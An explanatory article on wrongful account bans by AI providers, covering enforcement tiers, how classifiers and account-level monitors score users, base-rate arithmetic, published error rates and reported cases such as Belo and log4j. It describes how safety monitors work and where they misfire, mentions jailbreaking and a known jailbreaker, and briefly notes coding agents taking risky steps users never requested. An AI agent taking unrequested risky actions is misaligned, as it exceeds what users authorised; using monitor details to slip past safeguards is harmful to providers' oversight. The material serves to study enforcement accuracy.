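# Wrongful account bans and appeals on AI services

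## What is an account ban on an AI service, and when is it wrongful?

Companies that sell access to AI models through a chat app or an API (the interface other software uses to call a model) monitor how people use them. They do much of this with classifiers, which are models that score a message, a conversation or an account for signs of misuse. The most severe response to a bad score is a ban, also called deactivation or termination, in which the provider closes the account. A ban is wrongful when the provider's own rules, correctly applied to the facts, would not support it.

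*Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post by xiehysh on OpenAI's public forum, describes what a wrongful ban may look like. According to the post, OpenAI closed the user's ChatGPT Pro account on 21 June 2026 for "Cyber Abuse". The user's team was building a commercial app and had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for security holes in the app and its servers, which the team also ran. OpenAI rejected an appeal and called the decision final. An OpenAI employee then replied that the matter would continue in the private support case, and closed the thread. Apart from the employee's reply, all of this comes from the user. OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed it publicly, and the thread ends without an outcome.

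### The measures short of a ban, and beyond it

The mildest measure is the request block, which stops one request and leaves the account open. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer whose request is blocked on the Claude API receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, with the policy area named, and can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and shows no text if a check fails. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says something similar about its notices.

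The next measure is fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the current arrangement. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 as possible offensive hacking, the older Opus 4.8 takes over and the user sees a label saying so. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how, in early 2026, OpenAI rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. Some of those checks applied to whole accounts, and OpenAI told affected users that they could regain the newer model by joining its verified access programme, which relaxes safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It also planned to move to request-level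 checks in most cases. This makes a large difference to users, because an account-level fallback continues even when their next question is harmless.

A warning does not restrict access by itself, but it gives at least some customers a deadline to stop the behaviour that prompted it. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic also warns API customers when violating behaviour across their entire API account reaches certain thresholds.

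A suspension limits access temporarily. OpenAI's help page on account restrictions distinguishes temporary safety suspensions from permanent closures, with a separate appeal route for each. A narrower restriction removes the user's access to one model but leaves the account open. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer whose suspicious activity exceeds a threshold can lose access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities while OpenAI reviews the activity. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that the systems "are still being calibrated" and may sometimes flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

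Beyond banning a single account, a service can remove a whole organisation, which is the measure with the widest reach. OpenAI lets a business that builds on its API attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for the individual end user. If the business does so, OpenAI can cut off one person for suspicious hacking activity, after human review and warnings. If it does not, everyone in the organisation may lose access. When OpenAI has high confidence that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier from its models completely, and it says it cannot at present unblock an individual identifier. An end user who may never have held an OpenAI account can therefore face something very like a ban that no review can currently lift.

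Anthropic says on its appeals page that it has put some organisations "on hold" for unusual activity while their members' accounts remain in good standing. The effect can be abrupt. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo, a company with 60 employees, lost Claude for 15 hours, along with the integrations, saved skills and conversation histories its staff relied on.

That list gives a fair idea of what anyone loses in a ban. A student whose account OpenAI closed in June 2026 complains, in *Account Suspension Appeal*, of losing debugging threads, discussions of papers and notes on experiments. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, although it may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation.

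Money is harder to recover. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* make prepaid credit non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise, and let OpenAI suspend or terminate the balance. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) also rule out refunds. They cancel a customer's credit if the customer closes the account, but do not address what happens if Anthropic closes it. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, which is uncorroborated, Sungat reports having both unused credit and a live subscription on an organisation that OpenAI had shut. An anonymous post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, also uncorroborated, says Anthropic banned a company's team accounts while its separately paid API account kept working and generated a renewal bill that no administrator could log in to inspect.

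### The grounds on which providers ban

Anthropic names three grounds on its appeals page: repeated violations of its Usage Policy, creation of an account from an unsupported location, and violations of its terms of service. OpenAI lists breaches of its usage policies and terms, and violations that continue after a warning. It also lists two grounds that don't require misconduct. OpenAI may restrict an account if activity suggests that an unauthorized person has accessed it, and may deactivate an account until the user completes a required identity or age check. An earlier version of OpenAI's page listed all of these as reasons for deactivation and gave customers in Italy 60 days to finish the age check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* also warns that using the services from an unsupported location may lead to a block or suspension.

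Many rules that can lead to a ban have nothing to do with dangerous content. Anthropic's Usage Policy, for example, has a section on abuse of the platform itself, which forbids using stolen payment cards, automating sign-ups, reselling access without authorisation, and training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A person can break any of these rules even if their requests to Claude are harmless.

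A ban is therefore weak evidence that someone asked for something harmful, and a count of bans is a poor measure of dangerous use. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. This single total includes breaches of its Usage Policy, its terms and its rules on supported regions, so readers can't tell from the total alone how many people were banned for harmful use and how many for something like signing up from an unsupported country.

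### False positives, base rates and precision

We need a few terms from statistics to discuss mistakes. Suppose a system checks accounts for one kind of abuse, and someone knows which accounts are actually committing it. Each account then falls into one of four categories.

| | System flags or bans the account | System leaves the account alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Account is abusive** | True positive | False negative (missed abuse) |
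| **Account is not abusive** | False positive | True negative |

A *flag* here is a mark that something may break the rules, made before any penalty. A *false positive* is a flag or ban on someone who did not do what the system was looking for. The *base rate* is the share of all accounts that are abusive, which is the top row's total divided by the whole table's total. *Precision* is the share of flagged or banned accounts that are abusive, or TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of true positives and FP is the number of false positives.

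Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty. People easily confuse it with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags. When abuse is rare, a system with a low false positive rate may still have low precision, because there are so many innocent users that it flags more of them than guilty ones.

Anthropic writes that its false positive rates are lowest for the classifiers that cover biology, the copying of its models' reasoning, and frontier model development. It gives no figures, and low false positive rates do not show what share of flags is correct. The share of bans that is correct can also differ from the share of flags that is correct. A provider that waits for repeated flags, or has a person review an account before closing it, should ban more accurately than it flags, but one that bans on a single score will not.

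### Three kinds of mistaken ban

People who complain of a mistaken ban may mean any of three different things.

In the first, the classifier misread the user. If xiehysh's story is accurate, it belongs here, since a team testing its own app looks much like an intruder testing someone else's. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes pasting the résumés of candidates for security jobs into ChatGPT. The résumés mentioned "exploit development" and "penetration testing" as past work, and OpenAI closed the account for cyber abuse. The false-positive explanation is the recruiter's, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

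In the second kind, a technical fault bans people who had not been flagged under any rule. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and said it was restoring access and dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an outside monitoring service's copy of the incident log, dates the issue to 5 and 6 June 2026 and says it lasted just under 17 hours. OpenAI did not say what the issue was, so a misfiring classifier remains possible, but its treatment of the episode as a service incident suggests a technical fault rather than a series of bad judgements about individuals. The kinds are hard to tell apart from outside the company. The student with the lost notes dates the ban to the afternoon of 5 June and believes that the fault caused it. The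 student writes that OpenAI had restored other people's accounts but had not answered the appeal.

In the third kind, the system worked and the facts are right, but the user objects to the rule. In *Appeal for Account Suspension / Request for Account Restoration*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user admits routing Google's service through a third-party tool, the reason given in the suspension notice, but says they didn't know such tools were banned. Users might also object to two rules in Anthropic's policy. One forbids depictions of sex acts, with no exception for fiction in that section, so a novelist who has Claude write an explicit scene between adults has broken it. The other forbids jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) without prior authorisation, and it applies to independent researchers who intend to report the weakness as well as to people who intend to use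 it.

Only the first two kinds are wrongful under the definition given at the start. When a classifier misreads someone, the rule does not cover what the person actually did, and when a fault closes an account, no rule was applied. The novelist's ban may be harsh or silly, but the rule does cover what the novelist did. An accurate reviewer would have to uphold the ban, so the dispute is about policy, and the remedy is to persuade the provider to change the rule.

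A ban that is "not wrongful" under this definition can still be unfair, since a company could eliminate wrongful bans by writing a rule that forbids nearly everything. The distinction is useful because evidence can show whether a ban fits the rules, but not whether the rules are good. The definition is also stricter than the providers' own wording. Anthropic's Usage Policy allows the company to terminate access if it *suspects* a violation, which, read literally, would cover any sincere mistake. Under the definition, a ban based on such a mistake is still wrongful because the user didn't actually break the rules.

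The first and third kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. Anthropic's policy expressly permits security testing on systems that the user owns or operates. Yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation (checking that a flaw can really be used in an attack) by people who have not gone through verification. Anthropic may intend such blocks, because it deliberately sets its cyber classifiers with a safety margin, which is larger for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models. Objecting to the size of that margin is a disagreement about policy. But if Anthropic *banned* someone for the same lawful testing on their own servers, the ban would contradict its written rules and would be wrongful.

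Bans on whole organisations are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Suppose one employee broke the rules and the provider's rules let it ban everyone in the organisation. The colleagues are innocent by any ordinary standard, but their complaint is of the third kind, against a rule that punishes them for someone else's conduct. If the employee did nothing wrong either, the provider has wrongfully banned every member of the organisation because it misread one person's conduct.

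## How do automated systems come to ban legitimate users?

A classifier scores text, images and account data, and the provider must infer from those scores whether someone is an attacker. Providers describe this process only in part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, is a public summary that omits details useful to attackers and states that thresholds for penalties vary by product and will change. A hypothetical penetration tester, someone companies hire to try to break into their systems, can illustrate where mistakes enter. In this example, the tester's account passes through every stage that OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft describes, though no single company necessarily runs them all.

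### From a message to a ban

Suppose a tester asks a model whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a client's login page. According to OpenAI's documentation of its own system, a fast classifier first determines whether a message concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. If it does, a second model, called a safety reasoner, assigns the content to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the category is too dangerous. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. If one detects it, Anthropic may steer the answer with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

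The category assigned at this stage describes the request, not the person who sent it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) separates harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from someone else's system, from "high-risk dual use", which covers complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning that stop short of theft or damage. The tester's request may well be dual use. If so, the classifier has categorized the request correctly, but the provider could still misjudge the tester. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. *Section 3*, a third-party digest of its safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a monitored category that includes vulnerability detection, which Anthropic describes as frequently benign.

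Images go through a different check. Anthropic computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each image that users upload to its own products, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. This leaves little to judgement, because the image has to match one already on a list. Detecting material that isn't on the list requires a classifier, which can misjudge images. A parent's photo of a child's rash shouldn't be in any such database, but a classifier might still flag it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* states that in the first half of 2026 the company sent the American clearinghouse for such material 12,614 reports based on hash matches and 2,018 based on the classifier. Anthropic doesn't state how many of these reports led to bans or turned out to be mistaken.

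Automated systems also use signals unrelated to content. Anthropic says it compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical usage, cross-references outside information about threats, and has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. It also bans accounts created in unsupported locations, so it must estimate where users are. Its description doesn't specify which data it uses for these checks. Fraud detection ordinarily relies on payment cards, network addresses and links between accounts, so AI companies probably use them too.

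The provider next combines what it has detected across an account's requests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI documented a system of strikes that tracked each account's risk over time. When an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI can also run additional checks on all of its requests, including those about unrelated subjects. Activity in Codex can affect ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky extends them.

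To find cyber misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. This can reveal a campaign whose separate steps look harmless. But summaries leave out detail by design, and one might omit a penetration tester's earlier remark that the client had signed an authorisation. This risk is inferred from the method, and Anthropic hasn't reported such a case.

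Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud, scores customers on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. It treats repeated attempts to jailbreak a model as a sign of intent.

A mistaken risk assessment can reinforce itself. OpenAI's Astra system card describes stricter refusals and wider monitoring for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. If a legitimate tester is wrongly placed in that group, their requests are refused more readily and more of each conversation is monitored. The same work may then produce more flags, which would seem to confirm the original assessment. It is unknown whether OpenAI corrects for this.

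An account with a bad enough score goes to review, which may be automated or human. OpenAI may escalate it to deeper automated analysis and "in certain cases" to manual review. That wording allows for bans that no person has examined. At Microsoft, an AI model does the review by default, and employees step in when the automated result is below a confidence threshold or when automated review is unavailable. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to exclude human reviewers, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic document, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions, while staff audit the classifiers and decide edge cases. Anthropic's 2025 description mentions both automated systems and human review but doesn't specify which bans a person must approve.

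The last stage is the penalty. OpenAI's options range from extra monitoring to a ban, and include inviting the user to apply for verified access. Microsoft emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, typically allows an explanation or a fix before suspending them. Our tester could show the authorisation at this point, which is the first documented stage where anyone asks for an explanation.

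### Why an accurate detector flags so many innocent people

A short formula shows how far a low base rate pulls precision down. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of abusive accounts that the system catches, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 0.1% of them abusive, and its system flags 95% of the abusive accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 95,000 abusive accounts and 99,900 innocent ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be innocent. These figures are illustrative, since no provider publishes the real ones.

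| | Starting case | Fewer false positives | More abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags | 95,000 | 95,000 | 950,000 |
| False flags | 99,900 | 9,990 | 99,000 |
| Precision | 49% | 90% | 91% |

Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten raises precision from about 49% to about 90%. A tenfold rise in abuse has the same effect, even if the detector doesn't improve. A claim like "our system is 90% accurate when it flags someone" therefore depends as much on how common abuse is as on the system itself. For the same reason, a rule that works well against a common abuse like bulk sign-ups may work badly against a rare one like bioweapons research. The column with 90% precision still contains 9,990 innocent people.

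Review should help if reviewers can tell abusers from innocent users in cases where the classifier could not. In the starting case, suppose they clear nine out of ten innocent accounts and mistakenly clear one abuser in twenty. They would uphold 90,250 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, again about 90% precision. A human reviewer who writes to the user and asks about the client might be able to do this. An AI reviewer with similar training that looks at the same text is more likely to repeat the classifier's mistake.

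Some evidence suggests that similar models do agree in this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors that Anthropic had built to spot requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two were separate language models trained as classifiers. The third was a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model that was answering. The two language models ranked the same exchanges more alike than the probe and a language model did, and combining the probe with a language model worked better than combining the two language models. The comparison used attempted jailbreaks, not innocent traffic, so it only suggests that a different kind of detector would give a more useful second opinion in the tester's case.

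### How false flags build up on one account

In practice the classifiers score every message, whereas the example above assumes the provider tests each account once. Even if the error rate per message is small, a user's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once grows with each message they send.

If a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 of an ordinary user's messages, and the user sends 5,000 messages a year (about 14 a day), the user will get an average of 0.5 false flags a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%.

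If all 99.9 million innocent users in the earlier example behaved like this one, about 1.4 million of them would collect three false flags in a year, which is fourteen times the number of abusers. A provider that banned everyone at the third flag would therefore ban mostly innocent users, even with a very good classifier. This is presumably one reason why the companies weigh severity and recency and add a review, instead of just counting flags.

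The penetration tester's work consists of looking for ways to break in, so suppose the classifier flags 1% of the tester's messages. At 5,000 messages a year, that comes to 50 flags, or nearly one a week. A limit of ten flags a year would spare practically every ordinary user in the example, but the tester would reach it in about ten weeks. Errors of this kind are concentrated in particular professions. Requiring more flags before a ban makes the concentration worse, because the only innocent users still banned are those whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

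An engineer watching the average false-positive rate would not notice this problem either. If one user in a thousand were like the tester and the rest were like the ordinary user, the rate across all messages would be 0.011% instead of 0.010%.

In research at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their detectors so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Two detectors with the same error rate on everyday chat can therefore differ in how often they wrongly flag a chemist's requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar but deliberate allowance in the original system. Its designers chose thresholds that limited added false positives to 0.5% on WildChat's longer conversations but to 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts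 that resemble harmful ones. These are upper limits rather than measured rates, but they show that the designers were willing to accept up to ten times as much error on harmless requests that look harmful, which some people make as part of their job.

The assumption that errors are independent is also false, and this probably matters. A classifier that wrongly flags a project file may flag it again each time the user reloads it. If errors cluster this way, fewer than 39% of ordinary users would get any false flags, but those who did would tend to get several, which is worse for users whose provider counts strikes.

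### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some error rates, but the rates vary so widely that citing only one could mislead readers. They vary mostly because the test sets differ.

| Source | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations from free and Pro users | 0.38% more refusals than without the classifiers |
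| Cunningham and colleagues | A month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% of queries flagged |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex monitor | Deliberately hard user prompts on cybersecurity | 77.8% of risky prompts caught, 37.1% precision |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex monitor | Deliberately hard model responses on cybersecurity | 88.8% of risky responses caught, 24.1% precision |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Benign biology requests chosen by the research group SecureBio | 4.7% refused |

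The 0.05% flag rate is the most useful of these figures because it comes from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier, and fewer than 1% of those queries were flagged. The 0.05% includes correct flags, so the rate of false flags per query can be no higher. It also covers only weapons capable of mass casualties. Providers may run other classifiers, with other error rates, for hacking, fraud or sexual content.

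Even within one domain, the refusal rate changes with the threshold. In the 2026 paper, a recalibrated version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production queries, about a fifth of the 0.38% in the original study. The two measurements used different traffic and settings, and the earlier one is based on roughly 19 extra refusals. I would not treat either figure as a fixed property of the technology.

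OpenAI reports a higher share of wrong flags, but on a test it built from jailbreaks that an earlier version of its monitor had missed and from cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk work. Nearly two out of three flags were wrong on the hard prompts, and about three out of four on the hard responses. OpenAI also says it tuned the monitor to catch as much danger as possible at the expense of precision. Real traffic contains far more easy cases, which raises precision, but also far less danger, which lowers it, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

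Cybersecurity experts labelled the examples by content, so a flag on the penetration tester's request would count as correct if an expert judged the request to be high-risk dual use. This weakens the provider's case, because precision here measures how often flagged material is risky, not how often the person who sent it is guilty, and legitimate professionals can send risky material without doing anything wrong.

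The SecureBio result shows how the error rate can rise as safeguards tighten. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. This test counts evasive answers by the model itself as well as blocks by a monitor, so part of the increase may not come from the monitor. In OpenAI's own biology test, which covers only the model's answers, refusals of benign requests rose from about 1.1% to 2.2%.

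The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic says the new model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than before. The blogger also notes that triggers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. These figures are second-hand, and benchmark results may not match ordinary use, but they indicate that the earlier settings flagged a great deal of work that Anthropic later decided to let through.

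None of these numbers is a rate of wrongful bans. The same flag rate per request can lead to different numbers of bans. At a rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 flags, which might be spread across 500 people, none of whom loses an account, or fall on five people a hundred times each, in which case all five might lose theirs. People can also lose accounts over location or payment, without any message classifier being involved. Calculating a rate of wrongful bans would require tracking accounts rather than requests, and then finding out which bans were mistaken.

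### The recurring causes

Providers most often attribute these bans to missing context about authorisation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might come from someone repairing a program or from someone planning to attack it. Permission is usually recorded in a contract that the classifier never sees. Users can say they have permission, but attackers can say so too, so the claim alone is weak evidence. I think this is the hardest cause to remove, because a better text classifier would still lack the contract.

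Sometimes the provider judges an ambiguous request by who usually makes such requests. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filters block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs whose source code is unavailable, because the people who do this are more often attackers, even though some have innocent reasons. This may be a sensible rule for blocking requests, but it's weak evidence about an individual, since it penalises the user for resembling a group.

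Automated systems make cruder mistakes when legitimate work shares vocabulary with abuse. The recruiter described earlier blamed phrases in the résumés they had pasted in, and OpenAI concedes that its systems may occasionally flag activity that has nothing to do with security. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains of a warning received during what the post calls normal software development, and lists logins, exports, backups and migrations as routine work. A classifier might confuse such tasks with stealing passwords or copying out a company's data, but this is a guess, because the developer says the warning didn't identify the prompt. Another user makes the same complaint in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*. Both accounts are unconfirmed. If they are accurate, even the people affected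 can't tell which cause applies to them.

Intent is also hard to judge in fiction. Anthropic writes in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that it trains Claude to recognise harmful requests disguised by clever framing or role-play. People do use stories as a cover, but a system trained to detect this may mistake a thriller whose villain explains his plan for a real request, because the two can contain much the same text. The report doesn't mention writers, and the link to bans is inferred from how the safeguards work.

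Automated monitoring has more chances to go wrong when people use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many steps. A user may type one sentence asking Codex to check an application's security, after which the agent reads files, runs commands and examines the results. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex covered the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the outputs. One request can therefore generate hundreds of items to score, several of which may contain the same misleading string. If the system treats a large number of items as a sign of persistence, it may judge the user to be persistent because of steps the agent took. The agent might also take a risky step that the user never asked for. OpenAI now monitors for unauthorised actions by the model separately from malicious users, but a command looks much the same in a log whether the user or the agent chose it.

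Shared networks and payment cards could similarly mislead the account-level checks. Students in one dormitory may share a network address, and so may customers of a VPN (a service that routes internet traffic through another location). A family or small firm may pay for several accounts with one card. If a provider links accounts by such traits, an abuser's ban could spread to people who merely share a network or card with the abuser. This is a plausible inference, and the problem is familiar from other online services, but no provider has documented it as a cause of particular AI bans.

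The last cause is better documented. The provider may know which organisation misbehaved without knowing which member did. Like OpenAI with its safety identifiers, Anthropic lets API customers attach a scrambled code for each end user but doesn't require it. Microsoft relies on user information sent by the customer to identify individual abusers. Without such codes, flags for all of a customer's users are recorded against the customer's account.

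False flags accumulate faster for larger groups. A company of 60 people, the size of Belo, would send 300,000 messages a year if each employee matched the ordinary user above. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would receive about 30 false flags a year and its third in about five weeks, even though no employee had done anything wrong and few had been flagged more than once. If a provider counts strikes as though the organisation were one person, a large organisation will look like a persistent offender because of its size. The provider can correct for this by dividing the count by the number of users or messages.

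## Which legitimate users have been banned?

Only the provider can see both what an account did and why a system closed it, so the best evidence of a mistaken ban is the provider's own admission. Such admissions are rare. Most other evidence comes from the banned users, who may well be honest, but they want their accounts back, and many are guessing at what went wrong.

### Bans that ended with an apology

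On 18 April 2026 Anthropic closed more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, the Argentine company whose app handles international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Mint reports that the notice cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account" but did not identify the signals or the rule Belo had allegedly broken. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that he could appeal only by filling in a Google Form. His post went viral, and more than 15 hours later he wrote that Anthropic had restored access.

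Molina described the ban as a "false positive". Anthropic's side is public only because Molina posted an email in which its Safeguards Team apologised for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal. The apology and full restoration within a day are strong evidence of a mistake, but they don't explain it. A classifier may have misread the routine work of a payments company, whose staff presumably often discuss fraud and card details. Or false flags may have accumulated across its 60 people, as in the earlier example.

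According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, the notice also told Belo that Anthropic's team had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings". If that is accurate, a human reviewed the signals before the ban and failed to prevent it, which is worse for Anthropic than the initial flag. The reviewer may have been careless or seen too little of Belo's activity to recognise an ordinary business.

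OpenAI's suspensions of 5 June 2026 are better documented, because OpenAI acknowledged the mistake on its own status page. According to Pingoru's copy of the log, OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and wrote about two hours later that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts. It announced a full recovery at 16:09, but was posting updates again three hours later and at 21:19 was still "uncovering some additional impacted users". It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, stating that the wrongly suspended users had their accounts back and had received an email. None of its updates included the number of accounts affected.

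At least two people say the repair missed them. One, the student who lost notes on experiments, says in *Account Suspension Appeal* that the ban came at 17:53 UTC, after OpenAI first announced a recovery but before it found the additional users. The student may have been one of those users, or OpenAI may have banned the account that day for an unrelated reason. An OpenAI employee moved the case to a private support ticket, and the outcome is unknown.

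Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, claims that OpenAI restored everyone caught in the mass ban except those who had appealed early and lost. Madbaron quotes an email in which support said it couldn't override a final decision and that this was frustrating "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place". The email appears to support the claim, but an OpenAI employee replied in the thread that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually.

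The same employee had earlier dated the mass suspension to 5 July, which seems to be a mistake. The status log dates it to 5 June, and Madbaron's support case number is lower than those of people whom OpenAI banned in late June. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its correction is right. If it is, Madbaron's ban was a separate decision made around the time of a well-known error. If it isn't, people who appealed promptly ended up worse off than people who did nothing.

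### The bans of late June 2026

Other complaints concern bans around 25 June 2026. A subscriber to one of OpenAI's most expensive plans, who did independent security work, started the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*. OpenAI had already admitted this person to Trusted Access for Cyber, its verified access programme, and the subscriber says their work had not changed in the weeks or months before the ban. An OpenAI employee replied that the company was investigating the reported bans and would post an update once it understood the cause.

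The subscriber later reported getting the account back, along with an email in which OpenAI wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access." The post is the only source for the email, but it seems unlikely that someone telling other users about a success would invent it. The subscriber had paid on 7 June and lost access on 25 June, but the restored account was on the free plan. After exporting the data, the subscriber was reluctant to pay for the service again.

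Others in the thread had less luck. One, who also claims to have passed OpenAI's checks for security work, reported a sudden ban. Another said OpenAI closed their Pro account on 26 June and immediately rejected their appeal. A third blamed a billing fault affecting subscriptions bought through Google Play. Similar posts appeared elsewhere on the forum that week. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026) describes several days of lost study and personal projects. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of more than three years says they renewed on 21 June and lost their account four days later.

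Some users suspected that OpenAI's fraud detection had caused the bans. OpenAI did acknowledge that its "abuse and fraud prevention systems" were wrongly limiting how much certain customers could use Codex, an incident that Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026) dates to 26–29 June. But OpenAI never connected these usage limits to the bans, and the earliest ban in the thread dates from 24 June, two days before OpenAI began investigating the limits. The fault could have existed before anyone reported it, so a common cause is possible but unconfirmed.

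The restored account makes the other complaints more believable because it shows that OpenAI wrongly closed at least one account that week. It doesn't show that every complaint was valid, since OpenAI would also have banned some accounts correctly that week, and someone banned for good reason could easily join a popular thread and claim to be part of the same error.

### Reinstatement without a reason

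Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a platform that lets people run AI agents from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. In April 2026 he posted an email from Anthropic revoking his access to Claude over "suspicious signals". A few hours later he said his account had been restored. According to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*, Anthropic gave no official reason for the ban.

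Steinberger suspected he was banned because he had been trying to get a feature that connected OpenClaw to Claude working, after someone he called Boris had confirmed that an earlier block was a classifier bug. If so, he lost access while working around Anthropic's own mistake. But earlier the same week, Anthropic had announced that it was barring third-party agent platforms like OpenClaw from using Claude because they strained its infrastructure. Anthropic may therefore have been enforcing that rule when it banned him, then made an exception for a prominent developer. The quick reversal is consistent with either explanation.

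A similar doubt applies to the jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator, whom OpenAI reportedly banned and reinstated in 2025. OpenAI lists bypassing safety measures as a ground for closing an account, and Pliny is known for doing that in public. If OpenAI banned Pliny for jailbreaking, it applied its rule as written and was lenient in letting Pliny back in. The ban would then not be a false positive, though someone could still object to the rule.

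### Taking apart your own television

In autumn 2026, the complaints turned to reverse engineering, or studying finished software or hardware to work out how it functions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, described a crackdown on the practice by AI companies. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises Koebler's report, distinguishes blocked requests from account bans. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was refusing requests to decompile programs (to turn finished software back into something like source code). The reported bans concerned only OpenAI's Codex, and the first dated from 12 October.

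The best-known case is OpenAI's ban of a security researcher called log4j. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that log4j became suspicious of "weirdly targeted ads" on a 2025 Samsung television and investigated its software. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, the software was encrypted, so log4j opened the set and connected to its circuit board to gain full control. log4j then posted a list of alleged privacy abuses, which nobody has independently verified.

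OpenAI closed the account on 23 October, about two days after those posts began. In its email, OpenAI mentioned "Cyber Abuse" and offered an appeal but, according to CafeF, described no specific activity. log4j put the loss at about $500, plus accumulated usage-limit resets. It is unclear whether log4j regained the account.

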